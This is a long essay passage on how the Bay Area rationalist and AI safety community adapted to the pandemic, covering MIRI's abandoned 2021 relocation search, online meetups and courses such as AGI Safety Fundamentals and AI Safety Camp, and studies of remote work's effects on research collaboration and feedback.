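MIRI came much closer to moving than the rest of the community. In September 2020, one of its employees replied to mingyuan's first post that the institute was very seriously considering a move to another country, most likely Canada, or to another part of the United States. The leading options were the area around Toronto, New Hampshire and a few other places in the Northeast. MIRI had not decided, but the employee advised people not to choose where to live on the assumption that it would stay.

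By May 8, 2021, the search had narrowed to the United States. That day, MIRI's communications lead wrote in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* that MIRI was moving "with high probability" and would probably choose a location within six weeks.

MIRI mainly wanted a place where its researchers could think unusually clearly. It sought a campus, or buildings that could become one, with at least 20 acres and preferably more than 50. The site had to be quiet and close to nature, but near enough to a city for restaurants, taxis and company. MIRI needed to house about 18 researchers and 10 other staff, and hoped that partners, friends and colleagues would also like the area and find work there.

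Few properties met these conditions. Staff spent hundreds of hours on the search and reduced long lists of candidates to 30 promising areas. In Madison they found no suitable property for sale. Elsewhere the land was too small or the buildings too cramped, or the zoning made it hard to build more. Only two of the 30 areas had a site that looked good as a campus:

| | Bellingham, Washington | Peekskill, New York |
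|---|---|---|
| Population | About 90,000 | About 24,000 |
| Nearest big city | Seattle, 80–120 minutes by car | New York, 65–75 minutes by train |
| Main attractions | Forest trails, a lively town, closer to the Bay | New York City, wooded hills, less building work |
| Main drawbacks | Few jobs, dark winters | Lyme disease, fewer amenities |

MIRI was also interested in southern New Hampshire, Austin and Reno, but had found no suitable campus in any of them. Its communications lead gave about a 50% chance that it would choose Bellingham, Peekskill or somewhere similar, and a 50% chance that it would give up on a campus and take ordinary offices in a city such as Reno.

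### Objections to Bellingham and Peekskill

The most serious objection came from an Open Philanthropy employee, speaking personally, to whom both towns seemed too far from a major city. The distance could make it much harder for MIRI to hire good people, arguably its most important task. People with working partners were the most likely to refuse, because a couple can find two good jobs far more easily in a large metropolitan area.

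MIRI described Bellingham as having few jobs outside the service industry, and said many residents were students, retirees or people working remotely for employers elsewhere. A student who lived in the area liked it very much but agreed that partners and friends could struggle to find work.

Peekskill was better for partners, who could work in New York. But several readers who had lived outside the city warned that an hour's train ride to Grand Central Terminal could easily mean a two-hour trip to the final destination. One reader calculated that a researcher who lived in New York and spent three days a week on campus could be with a partner there five evenings a week, compared with only three for someone who lived on campus and went to the city at weekends. MIRI was thinking more of the second arrangement, because it wanted as many staff as possible to work near Peekskill.

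MIRI could have lost people it already had because of the winter darkness in Bellingham. One commenter with severe seasonal depression, who had expected to take part in the move, estimated a 40% chance of leaving within a year or two if MIRI went to the Seattle area. The commenter had kept quiet until then to avoid complicating the decision.

By this time MIRI was also considering how easily others could follow it, and it listed the number of rationalists who might want to live in each area among its biggest open questions. The replies were more encouraging than mingyuan's count of five. One reader gave an 80% chance of moving fairly soon to Austin or the New York area if a hub began to form there. For the other three favourites, the chance was a little over half and depended more on a community forming. But this reader was interested enough to write a long comment, and stating an intention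 did not commit them to moving. Many other readers recommended other places, including Pittsburgh, Providence, Richmond and Scotland.

One reader proposed buying a large plot in Orinda, in the hills near Berkeley, which would have avoided most of these objections. Lots of 16 to 30 acres were on sale there for about $1 million, and researchers could have had quiet, wooded surroundings while staying near their friends. The reader acknowledged a substantial risk of fire, which was among the reasons people wanted to leave California.

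### The decision to stay

In late June 2021, Blake Borgeson, the MIRI board member who had led the search, announced that the institute would not leave the Bay Area unless some new reason arose. He said the main reason was uncertainty about MIRI's strategy. After reviewing its research in December 2020, MIRI was less sure what it should be doing, and it did not want to pay the large up-front cost of a move based on a guess about what it would look like in two or five years.

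This reason would have applied to almost any destination. A campus built for about 30 people doing quiet theoretical work is a good investment if the institute is still doing that work five years later, but it may be a hindrance if by then the institute has grown tenfold or needs to be near AI companies or government. One reader had warned in May that a research institute in the woods would leave MIRI less flexible if circumstances changed.

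mingyuan had wanted MIRI to stay for the sake of the community, but it stayed mainly because it was unsure about its own future. The drawbacks of the two towns were a secondary reason. Bellingham had begun to seem too isolated and its winters too dark. The area around Peekskill had some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country, and MIRI was still investigating the risk of long-term disability when it ended the search. Borgeson said readers' comments had been important input, but he did not mention hiring or how many people were likely to follow MIRI.

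Despite the decision, Borgeson expected MIRI to put less emphasis on its Berkeley base over the next 12 months or so, with some staff living and working elsewhere. The institute kept its base and let individuals disperse, so it did not have to find one place that suited everyone.

The long search had also affected people outside MIRI. During the search, one reader asked for news, ideally that week, because they had to decide where to live next and MIRI's location might be a factor. People who would have followed the institute had to wait for its decision or choose where to live without knowing it.

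### Checking the 2020 forecast

Vaniver's forecast that MIRI would probably stay was right, although for several weeks in 2021 it seemed likely to be wrong. Because he put the probability at just over 50%, one correct result is almost no evidence about his judgement. Although MIRI stayed, its staff had dispersed, and Borgeson expected some of them not to come back.

Vaniver's other estimate, that more than three quarters of the Bay Area's members would stay or come back, is harder to check. If mingyuan's guess that less than 25% stayed through lockdown held for the whole Bay Area, his estimate would require more than two thirds of those who left to return. If half returned, only about 62% of members would have stayed or come back. The community's central figures have changed, which suggests that he was too optimistic, but newcomers can take over leading roles even when many former members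 come back.

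## Online meetups, conferences and courses as substitutes

From March 2020, people who could no longer meet in Berkeley, or who had left, tried to do online what they had done there in person. They met on websites, on calls and in virtual rooms for talks, courses, work or company.

Each online substitute replaces a particular kind of in-person activity, and a venue that works well for lectures may be useless for making friends. For a talk, an audience has to turn up once at an agreed time, while a course needs the same few people to come back every week. In a working session, people want company but little conversation. Chance meetings happen only if people are around without an appointment, and friendships usually take many meetings over months or years.

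Working sessions had gone online well before the pandemic. LessWrong's post index *Online Socialization* includes two posts from 2015 about an online study hall for the site's readers. Parties and meetups moved online quickly in 2020. On March 27, less than two weeks after the Bay Area's stay-at-home orders, a member asked which online tools were best for meetups. In April, members wrote about the technology for internet parties and the best virtual worlds for hanging out.

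### How Gather Town works

Many of them settled on Gather Town, a website that combines video calls with a two-dimensional map like that of an old computer game. Each user steers a small figure around the map. When two figures come close, their users' cameras and microphones connect, and the call ends when the figures move apart. Map builders can add private areas or a stage microphone that broadcasts to the whole room.

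This design was meant to fix a weakness of ordinary video calls, in which only one person can usefully speak at a time. Most people on a 30-person call just listen, but the same group could stand in threes on a map and have ten conversations at once. They could also see who was talking to whom, move over to a friend and leave without ending anyone's call. Users hoped this would bring back the chance meetings that had been one of Berkeley's main attractions.

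### The Walled Garden

In the autumn of 2020, the LessWrong team built a Gather Town map called the Walled Garden. They worked in it for a couple of weeks, then opened it to the public on October 18 with a four-hour party. Guests needed an invitation code, and the codes expired, which the team thought would keep the quality of conversation high.

That December, the team offered the Garden to organisers of local LessWrong and Slate Star Codex meetups. LessWrong paid all the fees, and organisers could keep an event private or open it to other groups. The team admitted that an online meetup was only an imitation of a real one but wanted to make it a good imitation.

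The largest event the team announced there was a New Year party, held with an online group for effective altruists. It was planned to last 16 hours, with countdowns for Britain, central Europe and both American coasts. The venue had a ballroom, a study for meeting new people and a region called Hell for complaining about 2020. One guest's favourite moments included discussing hopes for the coming year and catching up with several people in the private areas. The party let people on two continents hold a reunion, although it is easier to catch up with people online than to get to know strangers.

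In *Garden Party 2.0*, Raemon (2021) invited people to see a remodelled Garden on March 7. He had rebuilt the central area to make it easier to change. The evening began with short talks, and then guests wandered around and chatted. He asked for feedback, and the two users who replied were delighted. One's only suggestion was to let people move around with a mouse. But both liked the Garden enough to comment on it, so their replies don't explain why anyone else stayed away.

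The Garden seems to have fallen out of regular use once people could meet in person again. Later that year, Habryka (2021) announced in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* that the team had expanded its work beyond the website to include office space in the Bay Area. The name is still used at LessOnline, an in-person festival for people who know one another from blogs, where the Walled Garden is an outdoor spot for sessions of up to 30 people.

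### The effective altruists' Gather Town

A similar space for effective altruists lasted much longer, probably because people went there to work. A volunteer set it up for coworking, and at first no more than six people were online at once. Regulars kept it open in the background while they worked, so that a newcomer would probably find somebody there. Shared timers let them take breaks together, which made it easy to stay in touch because they were going to take breaks anyway and nobody had to arrange a call.

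Large numbers came only for events. About 60 to 80 people attended an unconference, a meeting at which participants run the sessions, and in 2022 the space hosted the social side of an online effective altruism conference. When the organisers invited other groups to share the space, they explained that a group might nearly fill it for a weekly meeting of an hour or two, then have zero to five people online for the rest of the week.

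Online drop-in spaces are usually empty because visits are spread across the whole week. If 100 members each drop in for one random hour of the 168 in a week, an average of 0.6 people will be online at any moment, and many visitors will find nobody there. Members can fill the space by all coming at the same hour, but they have to arrange that in advance. In Berkeley, residents could meet by chance because they were already there for other reasons.

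Gather also charged by the number of people who could be online at once, so organizers had to pay for enough places to cover the busiest hour. After the company cut its free plan from 25 users to 10, the Centre for Effective Altruism agreed to fund 30 to 40 places. On September 15, 2025, Gather ended the free plan and raised its price for annual subscribers from $5.95 to $12 per user per month (Gather, 2025). At list prices, 60 places would have gone from $4,284 to $8,640 a year, although nonprofits can get a discount. Even the higher figure is only about two months' rent on the three-bedroom house on Ward Street in 2017.

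The effective altruists' coworking space stayed open after the increase. According to a notice on the EA Forum, it still had 60 places and individuals could use it free. Anima International, an animal advocacy charity, was paying most of the cost because it used the space for large staff meetings, so the space could close if Anima moved elsewhere.

### Conferences and chance meetings

The most informative test of Gather Town came from outside the community, when NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, used it for nearly 2,000 research posters in December 2020. Two earlier conferences had given each poster its own Zoom call, and presenters had often sat alone for two hours. Visitors were reluctant to join in case they ended up alone with the presenter.

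The NeurIPS organisers grouped posters by theme in rooms of up to 20. Markings on the virtual carpet showed who was listening to a presentation and who was only passing by. In a survey after the conference, 75% of people who attended the poster sessions said they enjoyed them and 8% said they did not. Attendees liked bumping into colleagues and seeing which posters other people were visiting.

The same conference's social space in Gather Town worked much less well. The organisers feared overcrowding, so they split it into several areas, scheduled nothing there and did little to advertise it. Visitors were too spread out to see one another. Afterwards, attendees asked for fixed social hours and a place for people who were happy to talk to strangers.

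Both spaces ran on the same software, so the difference must come from how people used it. A poster session has a start time, and each poster gives strangers something to talk about. Better publicity might have filled the social space, but the comparison suggests that people will meet by chance online when they have another reason to be there at the same time.

AI safety researchers used the same tools for their meetings. CHAI held its annual workshop on Zoom and Gather Town in June 2021, with more than 150 attendees (CHAI, 2021).

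### AGI Safety Fundamentals

Courses were the most successful online substitute. Before 2021, people who wanted to learn more after reading a popular book on AI safety often spent months reading blog posts alone. Some cities had reading groups, but these could be hard to join. In Cambridge, England, newcomers to the local group lacked the background to follow the discussion and often did not return, while its most knowledgeable members learned little.

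Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to write a proper curriculum for Cambridge and elsewhere. It became AGI Safety Fundamentals, a free online course. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Ten leaders of local groups tried the course in early 2021. The organiser expected about 50 applications for the next round that summer and received more than 250. He suspected lockdowns explained part of the demand.

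The course admitted 168 people and put them in groups of about five with similar technical knowledge. Each week, participants read for about two hours and then discussed the reading for 90 minutes on a video call with a facilitator. After seven weeks, they could spend another four on a small project of their own.

About 120 of the 168 participants, or 71%, came to at least three quarters of the discussions. Far fewer came to the optional events, with an average of around 30 at talks by researchers and about ten at each of the two socials. The main reasons people gave for missing talks were time zones and short notice, not tiredness with video calls. The weekly discussions also had the advantage that everyone in a group of five notices an absence. Many participants said the weekly appointment got them to do the reading.

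People also drop out of in-person courses. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes campus reading groups that used an adapted version of the same curriculum. About 130 people enrolled, and about 60 were still attending towards the end of a three-month period. The two courses measured attendance differently, so this doesn't show that the online course retained a larger share of its participants, but it does make it hard to attribute most of its dropout to the online format.

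The best figures on careers come from the 2022 round, which offered places to 342 people at a cost of £440 each. Of these, 18 were working on AI safety when they applied, and 123 were doing so roughly full-time by early 2024.

Most of that increase of 105 would probably have happened anyway, since 85 had already planned to enter the field, though the organisers thought the course had helped them enter it sooner. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied, and the organisers believed that most of them would not be in the field without the course. If the course is credited with all 20, it changed the careers of just under 6% of its students, at a cost of about £7,500 per career changed. That is a good result for a course taught by weekly video call, though the organisers were assessing their own work.

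The course continued after the lockdowns, and its organisers went on to run it through BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and half submitted a project, up from 17% in February 2023. BlueDot had started keeping people in the same group during the project phase and asking them to set goals, but Jones was not certain which of its changes had caused the increase. Few people signed up for the optional coworking events. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, a secondhand summary, BlueDot had more than 6,000 alumni across all its subjects by 2026 and was running courses monthly.

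### AI Safety Camp and SPAR

Research is harder to move online than reading, because beginners need supervision and have to divide up the work. AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers in small research teams, held its earliest camps in person, then went virtual and stayed that way. At one virtual camp, six teams spent four months agreeing on a research proposal, working in intensive sprints and presenting their results at a final online weekend. A later virtual camp had 14 teams.

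Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* traced 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of them virtual. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp and had since published something beyond their camp project. After excluding those who already had research experience in AI or related fields, Arb counted eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. It estimated the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

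This percentage is close to the course's, but the two are not directly comparable. Arb looked for publications, while the course's organisers looked for jobs and asked whether people had planned to enter the field. Both guessed at what would have happened without the programmes. The camp's organisers also commissioned Arb's assessment, and two of Arb's directors were camp alumni, as Arb disclosed.

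Going online may have weakened one of the camp's benefits. One alumnus said the most important thing the camp gave them was probably the encouragement to believe they could do this kind of research, and guessed that this effect is 20 times stronger in person. In a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a participant from 2021–22 called the camp extremely cheap but less useful than MATS, a full-time, in-person research programme. The extra hours at MATS may account for much of the difference in usefulness.

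AI Safety Camp had plenty of applicants but little money. In early 2024, with 130 participants working on 26 projects, it warned that it would probably close without more donations. It survived and ran its 11th edition online from January to April 2026. For the 12th, it was seeking up to $126,000 to cover its basic costs.

SPAR, a newer programme, also works remotely and part-time, with experienced researchers supervising small projects.

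### Friendships made online

Participants in the 2021 course often said that getting to know other people was one of its main benefits, and one said the community was probably the biggest benefit. But they had few opportunities to meet anyone outside their own group. The organisers used an app that paired people at random for a weekly chat, and its free version could match only 24 of the roughly 200 people on the course. The full version cost $479 a month, which an organiser thought was ridiculously expensive.

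Arb's survey of former campers gives the clearest figure on lasting contact. The median respondent had been in touch with five other participants since the camp and would feel comfortable contacting five. Only 24 people replied, about a tenth of all alumni, and some had probably attended the early in-person camps. People who had made friends may also have been more likely to reply.

Five useful acquaintances can help someone a lot in looking for a collaborator or a job, but they are a poor replacement for the social life people had in Berkeley. Online venues worked best for keeping up existing friendships, as at the New Year party, or for giving strangers a shared task. At least two people who met in the effective altruists' Gather Town later met in person.

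### Who gained

People who had never lived in a hub gained the most from meeting online. A weekly video call was worse than dinner with friends in Berkeley, but it could be the first chance for someone in a city with no other AI safety researchers to discuss the subject with anyone. Most of the people on the 2021 course lived outside Britain, where its organisers were based. People could also join remote programmes without getting a visa or moving, and could fit many of them around a job or a degree. AI Safety Camp describes its reach beyond the Bay Area and London as one of its main strengths and gives India as an example of where its newcomers live.

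Distance still caused problems for the 2021 course. Its scheduling software worked badly for people outside the British time zone. Groups spread across distant time zones had trouble rescheduling, and some lost all their members. Going online also did little to balance the course's gender ratio. Among participants who answered the closing survey, 82% were men, about the same proportion as among American computer science graduates.

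NeurIPS had always met in person, but its organisers thought small mentoring sessions with senior researchers were easier to arrange online than at a physical conference, where junior attendees had struggled to find these researchers.

As travel became possible again, organisers held more intensive training in person. LASR Labs advertised a full-time, 13-week research programme in London for the summer of 2026, and Cambridge ERA:AI planned a ten-week in-person fellowship for early 2027. Another Cambridge programme began with a week in person in July 2026, followed by 8 to 10 weeks of remote research that participants could fit around a job or degree.

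## What happened to research done away from the office

In 2020, researchers who already had jobs had to continue projects they had begun in an office. Many worked remotely and communicated with colleagues by text, call or video. But some people who described their work as "remote" had much more company than others.

### Four arrangements

Someone working alone at home may go for weeks without seeing a colleague. A distributed team has members in two or more places, though some of them may share an office. Hybrid staff split their time between a shared office and home on a regular schedule. A live-work group is a few colleagues who live and work in one house, away from their organisation's office.

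| Arrangement | Colleagues seen in person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alone at home | None in an ordinary week | A programmer who keeps a Berkeley job after moving back to her parents' town |
| Distributed team | Only those at the same site | Co-authors at universities in different cities |
| Hybrid work | Most of the team, on office days | Three days a week in the office and two at home |
| Live-work group | Housemates, every day | MIRI researchers in the countryside in 2020 |

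Members of a live-work group are still co-located, meaning they work in the same building or near enough to meet without planning a trip. They may even see each other more than they did at the office. If such a group does well, that may count in favour of the countryside or of living with colleagues, but it is not evidence that researchers can work well apart.

An organisation can also combine these arrangements. If ten researchers move into two houses in different states, each house is a live-work group and the ten together are a distributed team. They will probably talk more than before with their housemates and less with the people in the other house.

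### MIRI's year in the countryside

MIRI moved most of its operations to more rural areas in March 2020, when its Berkeley office became unavailable. Many of its researchers spent the rest of the year in live-work groups. In its December update, MIRI (2020) reported that many found surprisingly large benefits in living somewhere quiet with several other researchers. They felt that research and coordination went faster. They got feedback sooner, put more effort into experiments that could settle important questions, and changed direction more often.

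Staff compared the new set-up to a research retreat. Before the pandemic, they had noticed that small retreats for effective altruists or alignment researchers seemed to produce unusually many productive conversations. MIRI accepted that much of this probably came from a retreat's novelty and fixed end date, but suspected that there were other causes too. It hoped to create a workplace that felt similar every day, which was partly why it searched for a campus.

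MIRI at first expected to spend between $6.4 million and $7.4 million in 2020, with $6.8 million as its best estimate. It then raised its forecast to slightly more than $7.4 million, and attributed the increase over its best estimate largely to relocating staff and taking precautions against the virus. That increase, a little over $600,000, comes to more than $21,000 for each of the 28 or so people for whom MIRI later sought a campus, or nearly twice a year's rent in a Berkeley group house. Some of these costs would not recur in a second year.

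In the same update, MIRI's leaders announced that their main research programme had largely failed. Since 2017, MIRI had been looking for new foundations for AI that would make its goals easier to direct. It wanted to avoid relying on gradient descent, which developers use to train most modern AI systems through repeated small adjustments. Nate Soares, the executive director, wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some of the project's staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project and others began exploring new ideas.

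Research outside this programme continued. Scott Garrabrant published his work on Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing an agent and its surroundings without assuming a fixed boundary between them. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. Evan Hubinger compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI and began mentoring two newcomers, who both produced written work that year. But MIRI kept most of its research private and called its public work unrepresentative, so outsiders cannot judge the year's output by counting publications.

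### Did the move help MIRI's research?

MIRI partly credited the new set-up for its decision to abandon its main programme. It said shorter feedback cycles had led to more changes of direction, of which this was the biggest. If MIRI was right, the set-up helped its researchers discover sooner that they were on the wrong path, which is valuable for people who think they have little time.

This is plausible, since colleagues who eat together every evening may settle in a few weeks a doubt that would otherwise have lasted for months. But in December 2019, before anyone left Berkeley, MIRI's leaders had already described the programme's progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. After another disappointing year, they might have made the same decision even if they had stayed in their old office.

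The upheaval may also have harmed the programme by slowing researchers down, since they had to find new homes and adapt to new routines during a pandemic. Soares did not list this disruption among his possible explanations for the failure, which is weak evidence that it was not the main cause.

To separate these possibilities, MIRI would have needed a comparison group, such as similar researchers who stayed in the Berkeley office, but the office was unavailable in 2020. Comparing researchers in live-work groups with colleagues who worked alone would have helped a little, although people who chose to live with their colleagues probably differed from those who did not.

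Too many things also changed at once to tell which one helped. The researchers had moved somewhere quieter, lived with their colleagues, and had fewer parties and visitors to distract them. Each possible cause would call for a different policy. If quiet helped, MIRI could have rented an office in a suburb like Moraga. If living together helped, several colleagues could have shared a house in Berkeley. If the benefit came from novelty, it would have faded on a permanent campus too.

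The evidence for any benefit from working away from the office is mostly researchers' own reports of how productive they felt. Studies of working from home often have this weakness. *A systematic review of the research on telework and organizational economic performance* (2022) describes several studies that linked remote work to higher perceived performance, and calls for stronger studies that follow workers over time.

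MIRI's later record is inconclusive. MIRI wrote in a later update that it had spent part of 2021 and 2022 still looking for more promising plans, and that in 2023 it had prioritised policy and public communication over research. The faster changes of direction therefore did not soon lead to a research programme that MIRI's leaders believed in. But the leaders had also come to doubt more strongly that anyone could solve the technical problem in time, and no working arrangement was likely to change that.

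### Other safety groups in 2020 and 2021

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group that studies how to prevent AI and other causes from producing suffering on a vast scale, grew even though it cancelled its planned research workshops. In its review of the year, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) attributed the cancellation to the pandemic. It decided against virtual workshops because it was short of staff and thought they would be so much less valuable that they weren't worth the effort.

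The center hired six people for its research team, a large increase for an organisation with the equivalent of about ten full-time staff. It also ran its first three-month summer fellowship, for which it received 67 applications and made 11 offers. Everyone accepted, although two people postponed until 2021. The center credited the fellowship with at least four hires and two grants. A small safety organisation could therefore recruit and train researchers during the pandemic, though they may not have done all their work from home.

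The loss of the workshops may not have affected the center's output until 2021 or later. One paper in its 2020 review grew out of conversations at a 2019 workshop. If papers often take a year or more to develop from a conversation, publications from 2020 mostly reflect how people worked before the pandemic.

The same delay makes it hard to judge how lockdown affected the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The institute relied more on informal contact than on formal management, so lockdown may have hurt it more than most. Its researchers still published widely in 2020, on subjects from international AI governance to how machines might learn human values. But Toby Ord wrote the best known of these works, *The Precipice*, before lockdown, and it came out in March.

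Organisations that started in 2021 had no earlier office routine to compare with remote work. One of them was Redwood Research, a technical AI safety organisation. MIRI recalled that in 2021–2022 it had helped set up a co-working space for organisations like Redwood. MIRI was then considering leaving Berkeley or had only recently decided to stay, but it evidently thought other safety researchers would benefit from an office.

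### Fewer contacts between groups

Economists and management researchers had much better data than the safety groups, because they could compare thousands of workers under different work arrangements. Few if any of these workers were AI safety researchers, so the results apply to safety research only as far as the work is similar.

When Microsoft sent its staff home in March 2020, some already worked remotely. Yang, Holtz and colleagues used this to separate the effects of remote work from those of the pandemic in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (2021). They analysed emails, calendars, messages, calls and working hours for 61,182 American employees from the first six months of 2020. They assumed that any change among the existing remote workers came from the pandemic, and subtracted it from the change among office workers. For example, if time spent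 with other groups fell by 5% among existing remote workers and by 15% among office workers, this method would attribute ten percentage points of the fall to remote work.

The share of collaboration time that employees spent with people in other groups fell by about 25%. Groups became more closely connected internally and less connected to one another. Employees also added fewer new collaborators and dropped fewer old ones. Remote work reduced their total hours in meetings and calls by 5%, and they sent more emails and instant messages.

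Many of these changes came as much from having remote colleagues as from working remotely. They could therefore have affected people who stayed in Berkeley in 2020, since even those with access to an office would have had few people to meet there.

The results match one of the fears about leaving a hub. A safety organisation can probably keep its own team in regular contact by video, but it will have more trouble replacing outside contacts like the one between Vaniver and Habryka. However, Yang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, measured communication rather than the quality of people's work. Their data also end after a few months, before people had much time to develop new habits. Rationalists who had met through blogs were already used to making contacts online, which may have protected them from some of the loss.

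### Ideas over video

People may also come up with fewer ideas when they talk over video. Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav tested this with 1,490 people at five sites of a telecommunications infrastructure company in Europe, the Middle East and South Asia, as Nature Asia reported. They paired the participants at random, some face to face and some on video calls. Each pair thought of new product ideas and chose one to submit to the company.

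The pairs who met in person had more ideas, and more creative ones. But the video pairs were just as good at choosing among their ideas, and Scientific American noted that the quality of the final idea did not differ between the groups. A research team that needs only one good idea may therefore lose little by meeting over video, though a team that wants many directions to explore would do better to meet in person.

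In the commentary *Virtual collaboration hinders idea generation*, Horvát and Uzzi (2022) called Brucks and Levav's work a first step and said the two thought that video screens limited how much information people could share. Brucks believed that people are most creative when their attention can wander, and recommended turning off the camera while thinking of ideas. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that the researchers had excluded a group of engineers in Poland, who met in a hotel conference room, often ignored the instructions and were preoccupied with coffee and cookies.

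Brucks told CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, that the effect would probably not weaken as people gained experience with video calls and with their teams, because it had appeared among working professionals as well as in the laboratory. This is some evidence, but the experiment gave each random pair one short task. Safety researchers may develop an idea with the same colleague over months, and they do much of their thinking in documents and online comments.

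Writing may even have an advantage over speech at this stage. *Getting with the times*, a 2018 review of how groups make decisions online, reports that teams using chat or email produce more ideas than teams meeting in person, because nobody has to wait for a turn to speak, but that virtual teams tend to make worse decisions. Brucks and Levav found that people meeting by video produced fewer ideas than people meeting in person but made equally good choices, so research on one online medium is a poor guide to another.

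Working alone could help too. *The impact of teleworking on employee idea generation* (2026) argues that people have more ideas when they can control interruptions and concentrate on a difficult problem for long periods. MIRI's staff also valued quiet, but they wanted their colleagues in the same house.

### Co-authors in different cities

The largest studies of distance and research use published papers. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compared teams based in one city with teams spread over two or more, using about 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents.

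They wanted to know whether a paper had opened a new direction or extended earlier work, so they looked at what later papers cited. If a paper replaces what came before it, later authors will cite it without citing its sources. Suppose that *a* later papers cite only the paper, *b* cite both the paper and its sources, and *c* cite only the sources. The disruption score is:

(a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

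If 40 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite both the paper and its sources, and 50 cite only the sources, the score is (40 − 10) ÷ 100, or 0.3. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96. The 2001 paper on the human genome, which extended a large body of existing work, scores slightly below zero.

The share of papers that were disruptive, meaning they scored above zero, fell from 28% when all the authors were in one city to 22% when they were more than 600 kilometres apart. Much of this gap reflects other differences between the teams. After Lin and colleagues adjusted for field, period, team size, the individual authors and several other factors, the share was 20.4% for teams in one city and 19.5% for remote teams. This difference is small, though statistically clear because the sample is so large.

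They found larger differences in who did what. They used statements of authors' contributions from 89,575 papers in four journals, and compared the same scientists when they worked in one-city teams and in remote ones:

| Share of scientists who took part in | Team in one city | Remote team |
|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analysing data | 58% | 50% |
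| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

Distance particularly affected work between junior and senior scientists. When a team worked in one city, the chance that two authors had conceived the research together was about 34%, however much their citation counts differed. In remote teams, it was 33% for two authors with the same number of citations, but 23% when one had 10,000 times as many as the other. A newcomer who works remotely with a famous researcher may therefore get useful technical work but little practice in choosing a research question.

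Some of this may reflect why people work with distant colleagues. A scientist who already has an idea may look abroad for someone with a particular skill, and that person will have had no part in conceiving it. Axios' *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas* (2023) cited the science writer John Timmer's warning that the cause of the correlation was unclear. It also quoted the sociologist Erin Leahey, who suggested that data analysis may suit remote teams because people can divide it into separate tasks.

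Lin and colleagues counted everyone in the same city as on-site, even if they worked at different institutions. Two Berkeley researchers who lived a mile apart and only spoke by video would have counted as an on-site team, and so would a MIRI live-work group, as long as all of a paper's authors lived in it. The study is therefore better evidence for living in a hub than for going to an office.

The study also included only journal articles, whereas many AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, and some of the safety work of this period appeared only on blogs. Distant teams did worse by one measure of success, but they received more citations on average in their first five years.

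### Whether the penalty has disappeared

Two months before that paper, *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), which shares an author with it, had reported a more hopeful result for distant teams. It used the same database, but called a team distributed if its authors belonged to different institutions and counted only the top 10% of disruption scores as disruptive. Among nearly 13 million teams from 1961 to 2020, those at a single institution were two percentage points more likely to produce disruptive research, compared with an average likelihood of about 10%.

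Chen and colleagues also followed teams whose members had worked at one institution and then separated. On average, these teams became 0.6 percentage points less likely to produce disruptive research. The decline grew to more than two points by the fourth year, so it was not just a period of adjustment.

But the penalty was clear only until 2010. It disappeared in the following decade and became a small advantage after 2015. The authors suggested that video calls, shared documents and chat had made distant work easier. In support, they found that distance did less harm where more people had broadband, although this result was only weakly significant.

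The University of Oxford headlined its press release about the paper *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely*, but the reversal it describes appears only in the last few years of the data. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, reported that remote teams did worse in every period. Different definitions may explain part of the disagreement. Chen's definition counts a team with one member at the University of Pittsburgh and another at Carnegie Mellon as distributed, while Lin's counts it as on-site because both universities are in Pittsburgh. The newest papers in the data also had the least time to collect citations, so their scores are the least reliable.

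The teams that separated are the closest match to the safety researchers who left Berkeley in 2020, because both groups had already worked together in person. The average result for these teams suggests a small loss that grows over several years, while the result for recent years suggests no loss. Neither result is much evidence about people who have never met.

### Feedback for junior staff

Junior researchers also need tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working beside others and seldom write down. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) measured the comments that software engineers at a large American online retailer wrote on one another's code, which are one way of passing on such knowledge. They revised their results in June 2026.

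Before the pandemic, some of the retailer's teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. Whether a team was split often depended on whether a nearby desk was free when a new member joined. When the offices closed, only the teams that had sat together lost much contact. Emanuel and colleagues could therefore estimate the effect of sitting together by comparing the two types of team before and after the closure.

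Emanuel and colleagues had data on 1,055 engineers and 174,014 comments from August 2019 to December 2020. While the offices were open, engineers whose whole team sat together received 23.9% more comments on each program than those on split teams. (The figure was 22% in the original version of the paper.) Most of the advantage disappeared when everyone went home. The best estimate is that losing proximity reduced feedback by 18.3%, or about one and a half comments per program. The engineers could have sent as many comments from home, but they asked fewer follow-up questions when they no longer sat together.

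The effect depended heavily on who was receiving the feedback:

- **New staff.** Those on teams that had sat together lost about two more comments per program than new staff on teams that had already been apart.
- **Young engineers.** They lost about two and a half.
- **Women.** They lost 38.9% of their feedback, compared with 13.1% for men, partly because they asked fewer people for comments when working remotely.
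- **Older engineers who had been at the company for longer.** The researchers could not detect any effect.

Teams split between the two buildings, a short walk apart, exchanged no more feedback than teams spread across the country. One distant member could also affect everyone else, because teams usually held the whole meeting by video if anyone was missing. When one teammate was in another building, people who still sat together exchanged 14.5% less feedback. A safety organisation that lets one researcher move to Nevada may therefore change how the others work, even if they all stay in Berkeley.

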